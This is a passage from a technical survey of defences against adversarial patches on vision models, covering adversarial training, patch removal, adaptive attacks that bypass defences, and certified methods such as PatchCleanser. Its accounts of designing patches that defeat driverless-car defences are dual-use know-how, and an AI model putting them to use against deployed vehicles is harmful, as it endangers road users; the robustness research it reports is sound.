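An absence of reported cases would therefore be fairly good evidence against repeated serious crashes at one altered sign, because a cluster of crashes attracts investigators. It would be little evidence against people slipping past cameras, or against single crashes that police blame on an inattentive driver. It would also be a weak guide to future attacks. Most cars that read signs still have a driver who can ignore a false reading, so attackers have had little to gain from altering signs. They will have more to gain as more cars operate without a driver.

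## Experiments with defences, and attacks adapted to them

A driverless car has no one on board to correct a misread sign, so its software has to cope with an altered sign by itself. In 2019, the two best-established defences for image models both assumed that the attacker's change would have a small norm. One was adversarial training, in which the model is trained on pictures with faint adversarial noise. The other was randomized smoothing, in which the model labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label.

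In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested standard adversarial training and smoothing on image files against Sharif's eyeglass frames and Eykholt's stop-sign stickers. With adversarial training, the most robust face model recognized fewer than 70% of ordinary photographs of ten people, and fewer than 40% when the frames carried a strong pattern. With smoothing, accuracy under attack was below 20% and often close to zero.

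The adversarial training had worked against the attacks it was meant for. When every pixel value could change by up to eight brightness steps, one adversarially trained face model was still right 73.6% of the time, while the undefended model was always wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the attack used in training and the physical attack.

### Training on rectangles

Glasses, stickers and patches all cover a limited part of the picture. Wu and colleagues kept adversarial training but replaced the faint noise with a rectangle of fixed size. The model's parameters $\theta$ should minimize

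$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{l,\,p}\; L\big(f_\theta(A(p,x,l)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ pastes pattern $p$ over picture $x$ at location $l$. Finding the worst pattern at every location would take too long, so the program splits the search in two. It first slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture and keeps the location where the loss is highest. It then optimizes the pattern at that location only. A faster version uses the model's gradients to pick 10 or 30 promising locations and tries only those.

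The table gives accuracy in percent on traffic signs. The attacker optimized the stickers for 1,000 steps with full access to each model, including the defended ones.

| Model | All signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7 | 25.0 |
| Trained on faint noise | 97.0 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2 | 62.5 |
| Trained on rectangles, full search | 92.5 | 90.5 |
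| Trained on rectangles, faster search | 95.8 | 84.0 |

Training on rectangles lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by 3 to 6 points. The result under attack is encouraging because the model had trained on one square, while the stickers are several separate blocks. But the test used only 40 stop signs.

The attack on faces placed a square patch at a random position. The next table shows accuracy by the share of the picture that the patch covered. The rectangles used in training covered about 10% of the picture.

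| Model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Trained on faint noise | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Trained on 70 × 70 squares | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

Training on faint noise left the model more vulnerable to the smallest patch than it was with no defence. Training on rectangles protected it against patches much larger than those used in training, but failed abruptly at still larger sizes. Ordinary occlusion may explain part of this failure, since a patch covering a quarter of the picture can hide much of a face.

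The figures above 95% probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker used one patch for all pictures and tried to force a chosen label. A patch made for a single photograph and placed at the photograph's most vulnerable spot would be a harder test.

How the training patches are made also matters. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks infrared models with a pattern of cold strips that a person wears under a jacket. On image files, the pattern made the model label a person as something else in 94.3% of cases. Further training on randomly bent and rotated copies of the pattern cut this to 15.3%. When the attacker optimized a new pattern against the retrained model, the success rate rose to 78.0%. The model had mostly learned to resist one pattern, whereas Wu's program computed new ones throughout training.

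### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences leave the model unchanged and clean the image before the model processes it. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* distinguishes between defences that locate and remove a patch and those that transform or reconstruct the input.

Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, relies on the observation that colours change abruptly inside many patches. For each pixel, the program measures how much the value differs from its neighbours, scales this to a number $g$ between 0 and 1, sets low values to zero and computes

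$$\hat x = x\,(1-\lambda g(x))$$

With $\lambda=1$, a pixel of value 0.8 in a busy area where $g=0.9$ darkens to 0.08, which is almost black, while a pixel of the same value on a plain wall, where $g=0$, stays at 0.8.

Hayes's digital watermarking defence uses gradients to measure how much each pixel affects the model's loss. It masks unusually dense clusters of influential pixels and fills them in from their surroundings. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12%.

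Segment and Complete trains a network to mark the patch pixel by pixel, extends the marks to a complete shape and blanks it out. Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the window's pixels with value $i$. A uniformly white window has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is half black and half white has 1 bit. If all 256 brightness values are equally common, the entropy is 8 bits. Jedi flags high-entropy windows as suspicious, but foliage and crowds can also have high entropy.

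### Rebuilding the picture

A generative model can replace these hand-made rules with a learned idea of what ordinary pictures look like. The program gives the picture to the generator, which redraws it as $G(x)$. An ordinary wall or face should come back nearly unchanged, while an adversarial pattern should come back altered. The program marks the places where the two versions differ strongly with a mask $M$ and can then fill them in:

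$$\tilde x=(1-M)\,x+M\,G(x)$$

DIFFender uses a diffusion model to detect departures from ordinary pictures. The model adds noise to the picture and then removes it, and DIFFender compares several results to locate the patch. NutNet also detects such departures, but much faster.

Even a perfect mask doesn't fully restore the picture, because the generator can only estimate what the patch covered. In the infrared tests of *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, an image repair method that had to locate the patch itself cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 45.3%. When the method was given the patch's location, the rate fell to 24.7%. *Jujutsu* (2021) detects patches and mitigates them in separate steps, which can spare ordinary pictures an unnecessary repair.

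### Putting the defence inside the attack

An ordinary patch attack optimizes the pattern for the bare model $f$. If the system cleans each picture with a function $D$ first, the attacker can optimize for the whole chain instead:

$$\max_p\; L\big(f(D(A(p,x,l))),\,y\big)$$

Steps such as masking or thresholding have no useful gradient. To get around this, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a method that runs the real defence $D$ in the forward pass but computes the gradient in the backward pass as if $D$ had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but often good enough.

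*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the two early cleaning defences. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of ImageNet pictures, as in the original tests. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence and attack | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing, attack ignores it | 78 | 75 | 71 |
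| Local gradient smoothing, attack includes it | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking, attack ignores it | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking, attack includes it | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Chiang and colleagues needed the approximation to attack digital watermarking. For smoothing, they calculated gradients through the formula above, which was enough even though the thresholding step blocks part of the signal. Naseer's group had reported that its smoothing defence withstood the approximate method, so surviving one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence will survive a different one.

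*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) points out that an attacker only has to fool the rule that decides where to repair in order to defeat Hayes's method. A trained patch detector has the same weakness, because it is itself a network that a pattern can fool.

### Eleven defences on the same patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 pictures with 94 different patches. The next table covers six of the defences, tested against patches meant to hide people. It gives average precision in percent over 11 detectors, and the lowest value for any single attack on any detector. The patches' designers had full access to the detectors but had not adapted the patches to the defences.

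| Defence | Average | Lowest | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to find regions that don't belong in the scene. It takes 32 seconds per picture, far too slow for a moving car. *PatchBlock* (2026) instead uses a lightweight cleaning step for small onboard computers and tests it on three well-known kinds of patch.

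Local gradient smoothing does well in this table, five years after Chiang and colleagues broke it, because none of these patches was designed to evade it. When Zheng and colleagues adapted attacks to the defences, a smoother patch easily bypassed local gradient smoothing, and Segment and Complete also failed easily. PAD held up best, and DIFFender was harder to bypass than NutNet.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result partly to its complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Neither reason is reassuring, because an attacker may find a better approximation for a complex defence and can average over a random one, as EOT does. They attribute Jedi's resistance to the fact that a patch with low entropy is also a weaker attack. This would be a more durable protection if it holds for attacks that cover more than a small patch.

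Defences were also limited against natural-looking patches. Under the dog patches by Hu's group, average precision was 73.5% without a defence and did not change with Segment and Complete. PAD raised it to 83.2% and NutNet to 80.5%. These patches did less damage to begin with, so a defence had less to recover. Zheng and colleagues found that the patches' fine detail was much like that of conspicuous ones, and suggest that detectors miss them because their overall appearance differs from that of the patches used in training.

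Retraining Segment and Complete on a wider range of patches raised average precision from 4.2% to 71.3% against one printed-clothing attack that was absent from the new training data. Another patch detector, Adversarial YOLO, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% on the same attack.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 patches from 3 to 9 metres away, in 540 frames. Defences that did well on image files generally did well here too. PAD was an exception, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. The patches were fixed, as they were in the tests on image files, so the results are little evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who redesigns the patch.

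### Spectral decomposition and adversarial training

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for strong patterns at several scales. Their program turns the picture grey and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For a block with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, it calculates three differences:

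$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

The strength of the pattern is $F=\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$. A chequered block with values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has a strength of 0.8, while a block from a plain shirt, with values of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.53, has one of about 0.02. The program also passes half the sum of each block's values to the next level, where the same calculation detects patterns twice as coarse.

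The program averages $F$ over neighbouring blocks and marks everything above 0.17 at the first level, 0.34 at the second and 0.68 at the third. It then blurs the marked areas. Coarse levels can blur a small, distant person completely, so the detector runs on four versions of the picture and merges the resulting boxes. That raises the time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

An attacker can evade the filter by using a pattern with little contrast. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the filter with a detector adversarially trained on pixel changes of up to 8/255. They argue that a pattern too faint for the filter to detect must change pixel values only slightly, and that the detector can withstand such changes.

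The proof shows that small changes in pixel values produce weak patterns, but not that large changes produce strong ones. For example, a flat grey square on a white shirt changes every pixel it covers by half the brightness range, yet has no internal pattern at any scale. The argument for combining the two methods therefore depends on the experiments.

They designed three adaptive attacks. The first calculated gradients through the blurring and the detector together. The second also penalized pattern strength, and the third kept every pixel value between 0.415 and 0.585 so that the filter would miss the patch. With the filter alone, Faster R-CNN's average precision against the three attacks was 71.7%, 71.9% and 58.8% respectively. Adding adversarial training raised it to 90.0%, 88.0% and 92.7%.

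The next table compares defences on Faster R-CNN, with an adaptive attack on each. The first two attacks are patches, one flat and one on a T-shirt that folds. The other two cover the clothes of computer-generated people, one with a repeating pattern and the other with four-colour camouflage. All figures are average precision in percent.

| Defence | No attack | Flat patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
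|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.7 | 64.4 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Spectral filter | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training (AT) | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| AT and Segment and Complete | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.0 | 26.1 | 41.0 |
| AT and local gradient smoothing | 95.0 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| AT and Jedi | 91.2 | 72.0 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
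| AT and spectral filter | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The combination performs best under every attack in the table and does not reduce performance on ordinary pictures of people. On COCO, which has many kinds of object, mAP fell slightly, from 37.4% to 34.9%. Jedi's figures qualify the entropy argument. Low entropy may weaken a small patch, but an attacker who controls all the clothing does not need high entropy.

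Camouflage remains the hardest case, probably because its few similar colours make only weak patterns. On FCOS, another detector, the combined defence reached 31.8% against camouflage. Adversarial training can also make a detector worse on ordinary pictures, where an adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored only 66.3%. Under the camouflage attack, local gradient smoothing did better than the spectral filter, by 60.4% to 53.1%.

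Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence against three tailored attacks and counted only the strongest, while they tested each rival defence against one. This makes the comparison stricter on their method, although they designed both the defence and the attacks.

They also replayed videos of people wearing both kinds of adversarial clothing, using 192 frames for each. The clothing's designers had optimized it against an undefended Faster R-CNN. Without a defence, average precision was 0.2% for the repeating pattern and 5.9% for camouflage. The combined defence raised both to 100%. But adversarial training alone reached 99.0% and 100% on the same videos, compared with 29.1% and 39.6% in the adaptive tests. The scenes also differ, since the videos were filmed and the adaptive tests used computer-generated scenes. Even so, near-perfect results on old recordings are a poor guide to how a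 defence will perform against clothing designed to defeat it.

### Unfamiliar patches and noisy cameras

A defender can't know which patch will appear next. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained detectors that use a simple classifier on features from an image network to tell whether a picture contains a patch. They trained each detector on one of ten patches from Pintor's benchmark and tested it on the other nine.

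When training and testing used the same patch, the best combination was right 99% of the time. On patches not used in training, the best one was right about 80% of the time on COCO and 77% on ImageNet. Random noise in the test pictures lowered these figures by another 5 or 6 percentage points. Even the new patches were closely related to the training patches, because Pintor's group had optimized all ten with the same method on the same three networks. Kumar and Agarwal report no attack adapted to their detectors.

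Noise can make the patches more effective. On ResNet-50, the patches produced their target label in 7.0% of pictures without noise and 30.3% with scattered black and white pixels. Noise alone would rarely produce the attacker's chosen label. Accuracy also fell, from 60.9% to 12.5%, but this is weaker evidence because the drop includes the damage the noise would do without the patches.

A system that detects a patch also needs a way to respond. A door lock can stay locked, but a moving car still has to be steered.

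### Defences for robots

Two defences from October 2026 intervene inside a robot's policy instead of cleaning its camera images. *PASA-KV* (2026) tests a guard for a world action model against three fixed patches that had reduced task success from 93.5% to 1.3%. Guarding five of the model's layers raised success to 87.5% and did not reduce success when there was no patch. Guarding all 30 layers raised success to only 49.7% and lowered success without a patch to 53.0%.

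*Detect and Suppress* (2026) first checks for a patch and intervenes only if it finds one. One test used an unoptimized picture of a robot gripper as the patch. In two versions of this test, the defence raised the success rate of the π0.5 policy from 30.4% to 46.4% and from 4.4% to 33.6%. Intervening all the time reduced success to zero, so a false alarm could be as harmful as an attack. The detector had been trained on runs with the same gripper patch, and the patches in the *PASA-KV* test were not adapted to the guard, so neither test measured how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

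### Assumptions that the attacks break

Each defence relies on assumptions about the attack, and the table pairs forms of attack with the assumptions they break. "No test found" applies only to the defence studies named above; other researchers may have run such tests.

| Form of attack | Assumption it breaks | Result with a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | Small change | Below 40% accuracy after training on faint noise |
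| Several stickers on a sign | One compact region | 90.5% accuracy after training on single squares |
| Two or three patches | One compact region | Slightly lower precision than with one patch |
| Patterned clothing | One compact region | Segment and Complete added no protection against the repeating pattern |
| Patch on 25% of the picture | Known size | 24 to 44% accuracy after training on 10% |
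| Natural-looking patch | Unusual texture | No gain from Segment and Complete |
| Low-contrast patch | Unusual texture | 58.8% precision with the spectral filter alone |
| Patch on a folding T-shirt | Flat surface | 62.0% precision with the combined defence, on image files |
| Printed solid object | Flat surface | No test found |
| Border around a picture | One compact region | No test found |
| Border of unexpected width | Known size | No test found |
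| Frames added to a video | Image input | No test found |
| Object in front of a laser scanner | Image input | No test found |

Some of the untested pairs have simpler remedies, such as cropping a border or filtering stray points from a laser scan, but an attacker can adapt to those too. For laser scanners, the closest equivalent of training on rectangles is Tu's retraining with random shapes on car roofs. In simulation, it held up well against a newly optimized object.

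## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

An attacker who knows how a cleaning defence works can often design a patch that gets past it. A certified defence has a proof that covers every pattern the attacker could choose within a limited class of attacks, called the threat model. Zheng and colleagues note that adaptive attacks therefore can't succeed within that threat model.

Let $D$ be the whole defended system, and let $A(p,x,l)$ again stand for picture $x$ with pattern $p$ pasted over it at location $l$. A certificate for a picture with correct label $y$ is a proof that

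$$D(A(p,x,l))=y\quad\text{for every pattern } p \text{ of the stated size and every location } l$$

A patch of 32 × 32 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 picture at 193 × 193 = 37,249 locations, and at each one the attacker can choose 3,072 colour values freely. No program can try every combination, so each method needs a way to prove its guarantee without doing so.

A certificate applies to one picture, usually a test picture whose label the researchers know. A picture that fails certification may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to show that it is.

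### Following the uncertainty through the network

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches in 2020, in the same paper that broke two cleaning defences. They treated each colour value under the patch as unknown, anywhere between 0 and 1, and calculated how far this could move every later value in the network. Suppose a unit computes $\sum_i w_i v_i+b$, and each input $v_i$ lies between $\underline v_i$ and $\overline v_i$. Its lowest possible output is

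$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,\underline v_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,\overline v_i+b$$

and swapping the two bounds gives the highest. If the correct class's lowest possible final score is above every other class's highest, no pattern at that location can change the label. The program then moves on to the next location.

These interval bounds are valid but loose. Suppose two units copy the same unknown pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and the ranges stay narrow enough only in small networks whose training takes a great deal of computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, certified accuracy was 51.9% for a patch covering 0.4% of the picture and 30.8% for one covering 2.4%. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar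 and Mittal, 2021) lists the method as computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

Solvers can find tighter bounds, though so far for tiny networks. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the picture into fixed groups of pixels and let the attacker change $k$ of them, each by an L2 size of at most $\varepsilon$. They avoid checking the groups one by one by using a single condition that every such attack meets:

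$$\sum_g\|\delta_g\|_2\le k\varepsilon$$

where $\delta_g$ is the change to group $g$. On handwritten digits, with a network of two hidden layers of 20 units each, this verified 91% of 100 samples, compared with 70% for the best older method. On a larger network with ordinary training, two older methods did better, at 84% compared with 69%.

The attacker in the 91% test could change only one group of four pixels, by a total of 0.1, and the proof ruled out only one wrong label. An adversarial patch can completely replace the pixels it covers, so this result is closer to a norm-bounded guarantee for a small area than to a guarantee against patches.

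### Counting what a patch can reach

Levine and Feizi's 2020 defence classifies vertical strips of the image separately, each $b$ pixels wide. One strip starts at every column, and strips that run off the right edge continue at the left. The final label is the one assigned to the most strips.

Suppose a patch $m$ pixels wide occupies columns $c$ to $c+m-1$. A strip that starts at column $s$ overlaps it only if $s\le c+m-1$ and $s+b-1\ge c$. The starting column must therefore lie between $c-b+1$ and $c+m-1$, a range of $m+b-1$ columns. Each strip in that range can switch its vote from the correct label to a rival, which shortens the lead by 2. If $n_j$ is the number of votes for label $j$, the correct label $y$ is safe when

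$$n_y-\max_{j\ne y}n_j>2(m+b-1)$$

If the strips are 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 of the 224 strips, so the lead must be more than 100 votes. A result of 170 to 54 passes, but 160 to 64 does not. The patch's height doesn't affect the calculation, so the certificate also covers a stripe 32 pixels wide running from top to bottom.

Each strip shows less than a tenth of the picture, which is often too little to recognize anything. Vision transformers worked better with these strips. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that three later voting defences built on vision transformers labelled 69 to 71% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and certified 38 to 41% against a 32-pixel patch.

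PatchGuard, which also provided the earlier measurements of local votes, applies similar counting inside the network. Its network computes each feature from a small region of the image, so a patch can affect only a few features. PatchGuard then masks any suspiciously extreme scores. However, using small regions also limits what the network can recognize.

### PatchCleanser

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, because it covers parts of the picture and leaves the network alone. It needs a set of masks such that every possible patch fits entirely inside at least one of them. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each side, the distance between masks $s$ and the mask width $m$ are

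$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

With $n=224$, $p=32$ and $k=6$, the distance is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge. A patch on columns 32 to 63 just fits inside the first mask, and a patch one column further right fits inside the second. Using the same positions for the rows gives 36 square masks, each covering about 8% of the picture.

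The algorithm, called double masking, has three steps:

1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree with the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label from the first step.

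Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat. Most masks leave part of the patch visible, so most labels are "cat". The mask that hides the whole patch gives "dog", and the label stays "dog" whichever second mask is added, so the algorithm returns "dog". The second round is necessary because the attacker can also produce minority labels. If another mask gave "fox", a single round could not determine whether to return "fox" or "dog".

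The theorem guarantees that double masking returns the correct label for every patched version of a picture if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. Checking this condition in the example takes 36 predictions with one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two, or 666 in total.

For the proof, suppose the condition holds and someone adds a patch. At least one mask, $M$, hides the whole patch. Under $M$ the patched picture and the clean one are identical, so the label is correct. Each step could go wrong in one way only:

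- Step 1 returns a wrong label only if all 36 labels are wrong. But the label under $M$ is correct.
- Step 2 returns a wrong label only if some first mask gives that label with every second mask. But $M$ is one of the second masks, and with the patch hidden the pair gives the correct label.
- Step 3 returns a wrong label only if the majority is wrong. The correct label under $M$ is then a minority label, and every second mask added to $M$ confirms it. Step 2 would already have returned it.

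The next table compares PatchCleanser's 2021 results on ImageNet with those of older defences, against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Times are per picture.

| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4.7 s |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 0.04 s |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 s |

The undefended transformer classified 84.8% of pictures correctly, so the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. With three positions along each side, for example, a mask would be 96 pixels wide and hide 18% of the picture. In Xiang and colleagues' fastest setting, processing a picture took 0.08 seconds and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

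The defender must also choose a patch size in advance. With 36 masks sized for the patch, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, which covers a quarter of the image.

### When a mask hides the answer

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to cropped pictures of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The defended classifiers labelled 94 to 96% of ordinary signs correctly, but certified accuracy was only 1.7% for a small network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. On the small network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50 to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs was certified. A mask in the middle of a speed limit sign can cover the digits,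 whereas a photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog with 8% of it covered.

They then trained both networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Training doesn't affect the proof, because the theorem holds for any classifier. Under an actual attack designed for the undefended network, the ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser scored 74.6% after ordinary training and 85.7% after training on masks. The ordinary network scored 76.6% without PatchCleanser, so the defence slightly reduced its accuracy.

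Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once per setting and tested it on 2,000 pictures. If a sign 75 cm across fills the picture, their guarantee covers only one sticker about 12 cm square, whereas the stop-sign attacks by Eykholt's group used several stickers.

### Newer results for recovering the label

Masking also works better on ordinary pictures if the classifier is trained on difficult masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Saha and colleagues (2023) used this kind of training to raise certified accuracy on ImageNet to 64.9% for a patch covering 2% of the image.

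Lyu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 75.5%, for their own method, which uses a single round of masks. They arrange the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide any given patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

Their theorems prove that the masks hide the patch $k$ times, but not that this rule then picks the correct label. With $k=6$, suppose six masks hide the patch completely and a seventh hides nearly all of it. If the classifier outputs the correct label, "dog", for all seven and "cat" for the rest, no label appears exactly six times and the system returns "cat". An attacker could also try to make a wrong label appear exactly six times. The 75.5% is therefore not a certified accuracy in the sense that the other figures are. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues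 measured for a defence that only has to raise an alarm, which takes just one correct round of masks.

The claimed speedup is also doubtful. By the paper's formula, its settings for a 2% patch require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions.

MRCert addresses a different problem. PatchCleanser's check requires a clean picture and its correct label, and a camera in use supplies neither. A check that every masked copy of the incoming picture gets the same label as the unmasked picture would fail whenever an attack had changed the label, because the mask that hides the patch brings back the original one.

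Zhou and colleagues solve this in MRCert with up to four masks at once. For a picture that seems to contain a patch, the program looks for one mask under which the label stays the same whichever three further masks it adds. If it finds one, even a second patch could not change the label the system returns. A second patch could restore the original pixels, so the returned label must be the one the clean picture would have received. The guarantee depends on the incoming picture containing at most one patch of the stated size. It also covers only the label for the clean picture, which may be wrong.

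The next table gives results on clean ImageNet pictures, in percent. The last column is the share of pictures for which the system would also issue a certificate after any allowed attack.

| Patch | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Also certified after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 (0.5%) | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 × 32 (2%) | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 pictures. Among those that fooled the undefended model, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger one. PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, could certify none of them. An operator can use MRCert's certificates to see which answers are safe, but over all 500 pictures MRCert returned the correct label less often than PatchCURE, at 62.4% against 67.6% with the smaller patch and 49.0% against 62.2% with the larger.

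MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, about 2.4 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues list a similar time for PatchCleanser, 38 to 40 hours.

### Raising an alarm instead

A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that a patch can't change the label undetected, and it needs just one round of masks. Suppose the model labels the clean picture correctly under all 36 masks. If a patch changes the label of the unmasked picture, the model still predicts the correct label under the mask that hides the patch, and the disagreement triggers an alarm. The check needs 36 predictions instead of 666, but clean pictures can also trigger the alarm if a mask hides something important.

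*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this to pictures that the model gets wrong under some masks. Its method, HiCert, certifies a picture if every wrong masked label has a confidence below a threshold $\tau$. It raises the alarm if any masked label differs from the unmasked one or has a confidence below $\tau$. The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch. The alarm goes off because the label under that mask is either correct, and so differs from the attacker's wrong label, or wrong with a confidence below $\tau$.

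For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, HiCert reached a certified accuracy of 82.0% with a threshold of 0.8, while the model itself labelled 82.5% of pictures correctly. The table shows the trade-off, in percent. False alarms are a share of the clean pictures that the model labelled correctly, and the other two columns are shares of all pictures.

| Threshold | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Certified, with no false alarm |
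|---|---|---|---|
| None (compare labels only) | 69.3 | 16.0 | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 25.6 | 61.4 |
| 0.7 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 51.5 |
| 0.8 | 82.0 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 0.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 13.7 |

With a threshold of 1, the system would certify every picture but also raise the alarm on every one. All the additional certificates go to pictures that set off the alarm even without a patch. The share of pictures a system could use without interruption falls from 69.3% to 42.4% at a threshold of 0.8.

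Zhou and colleagues accept this drawback for safety-critical systems, where a human or a backup can take over. At a threshold of 0.8, 97.5% of the pictures that raise no alarm are labelled correctly, compared with 91.3% under the simpler rule. This may be a good trade for a checkpoint that can send doubtful cases to a guard, but Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep such a system from ever giving an answer just by showing it a patch. An alarm figure of 82.0% and a recovery figure of 62.1% therefore measure different things, and the higher one isn't evidence of a better defence.

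### Segmentation and object detection

In segmentation, a certificate applies to each pixel separately. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) present Demasked Smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* and describe it as the first method of its kind. A model can't label a masked pixel, so an image-repair network first fills in the masked areas, and an ordinary segmentation model then labels the repaired picture.

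To recover labels, the program divides the picture into columns as wide as the patch and makes, for example, five copies. Each copy shows every fifth column, and the repair network fills in the rest. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label, at least three votes for it remain under any attack, so the majority can't change. To detect an attack, the program instead hides one band at a time, so that each copy keeps most of the picture, and compares the results with the ordinary output.

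On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes, the method certified 46% of pixels for recovery against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, and 63% for raising an alarm against a patch covering 1%. Certifying the 2,000 test images on five graphics cards took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for the alarm.

These certificates guarantee that a pixel's label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. An average over pixels can also hide the cases that matter most. Large areas such as sky and road are easy to fill in from a few visible columns, while a distant pedestrian may be visible in only one of the five copies. The repair network would have to generate that person in the other four, so the 46% of pixels that are certified could include very few that belong to pedestrians.

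For object detection, Yatsura and colleagues name two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, both against patches that hide objects. Masking suits that goal because a program can run the detector on every masked copy of the image and pool the boxes. An object detected in the copy whose mask covers the patch then stays in the pool, whatever the attacker does to the other copies. Pooling can't keep out false objects, because any false object the patch creates in one copy also enters the pool.

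### Several patches and other shapes

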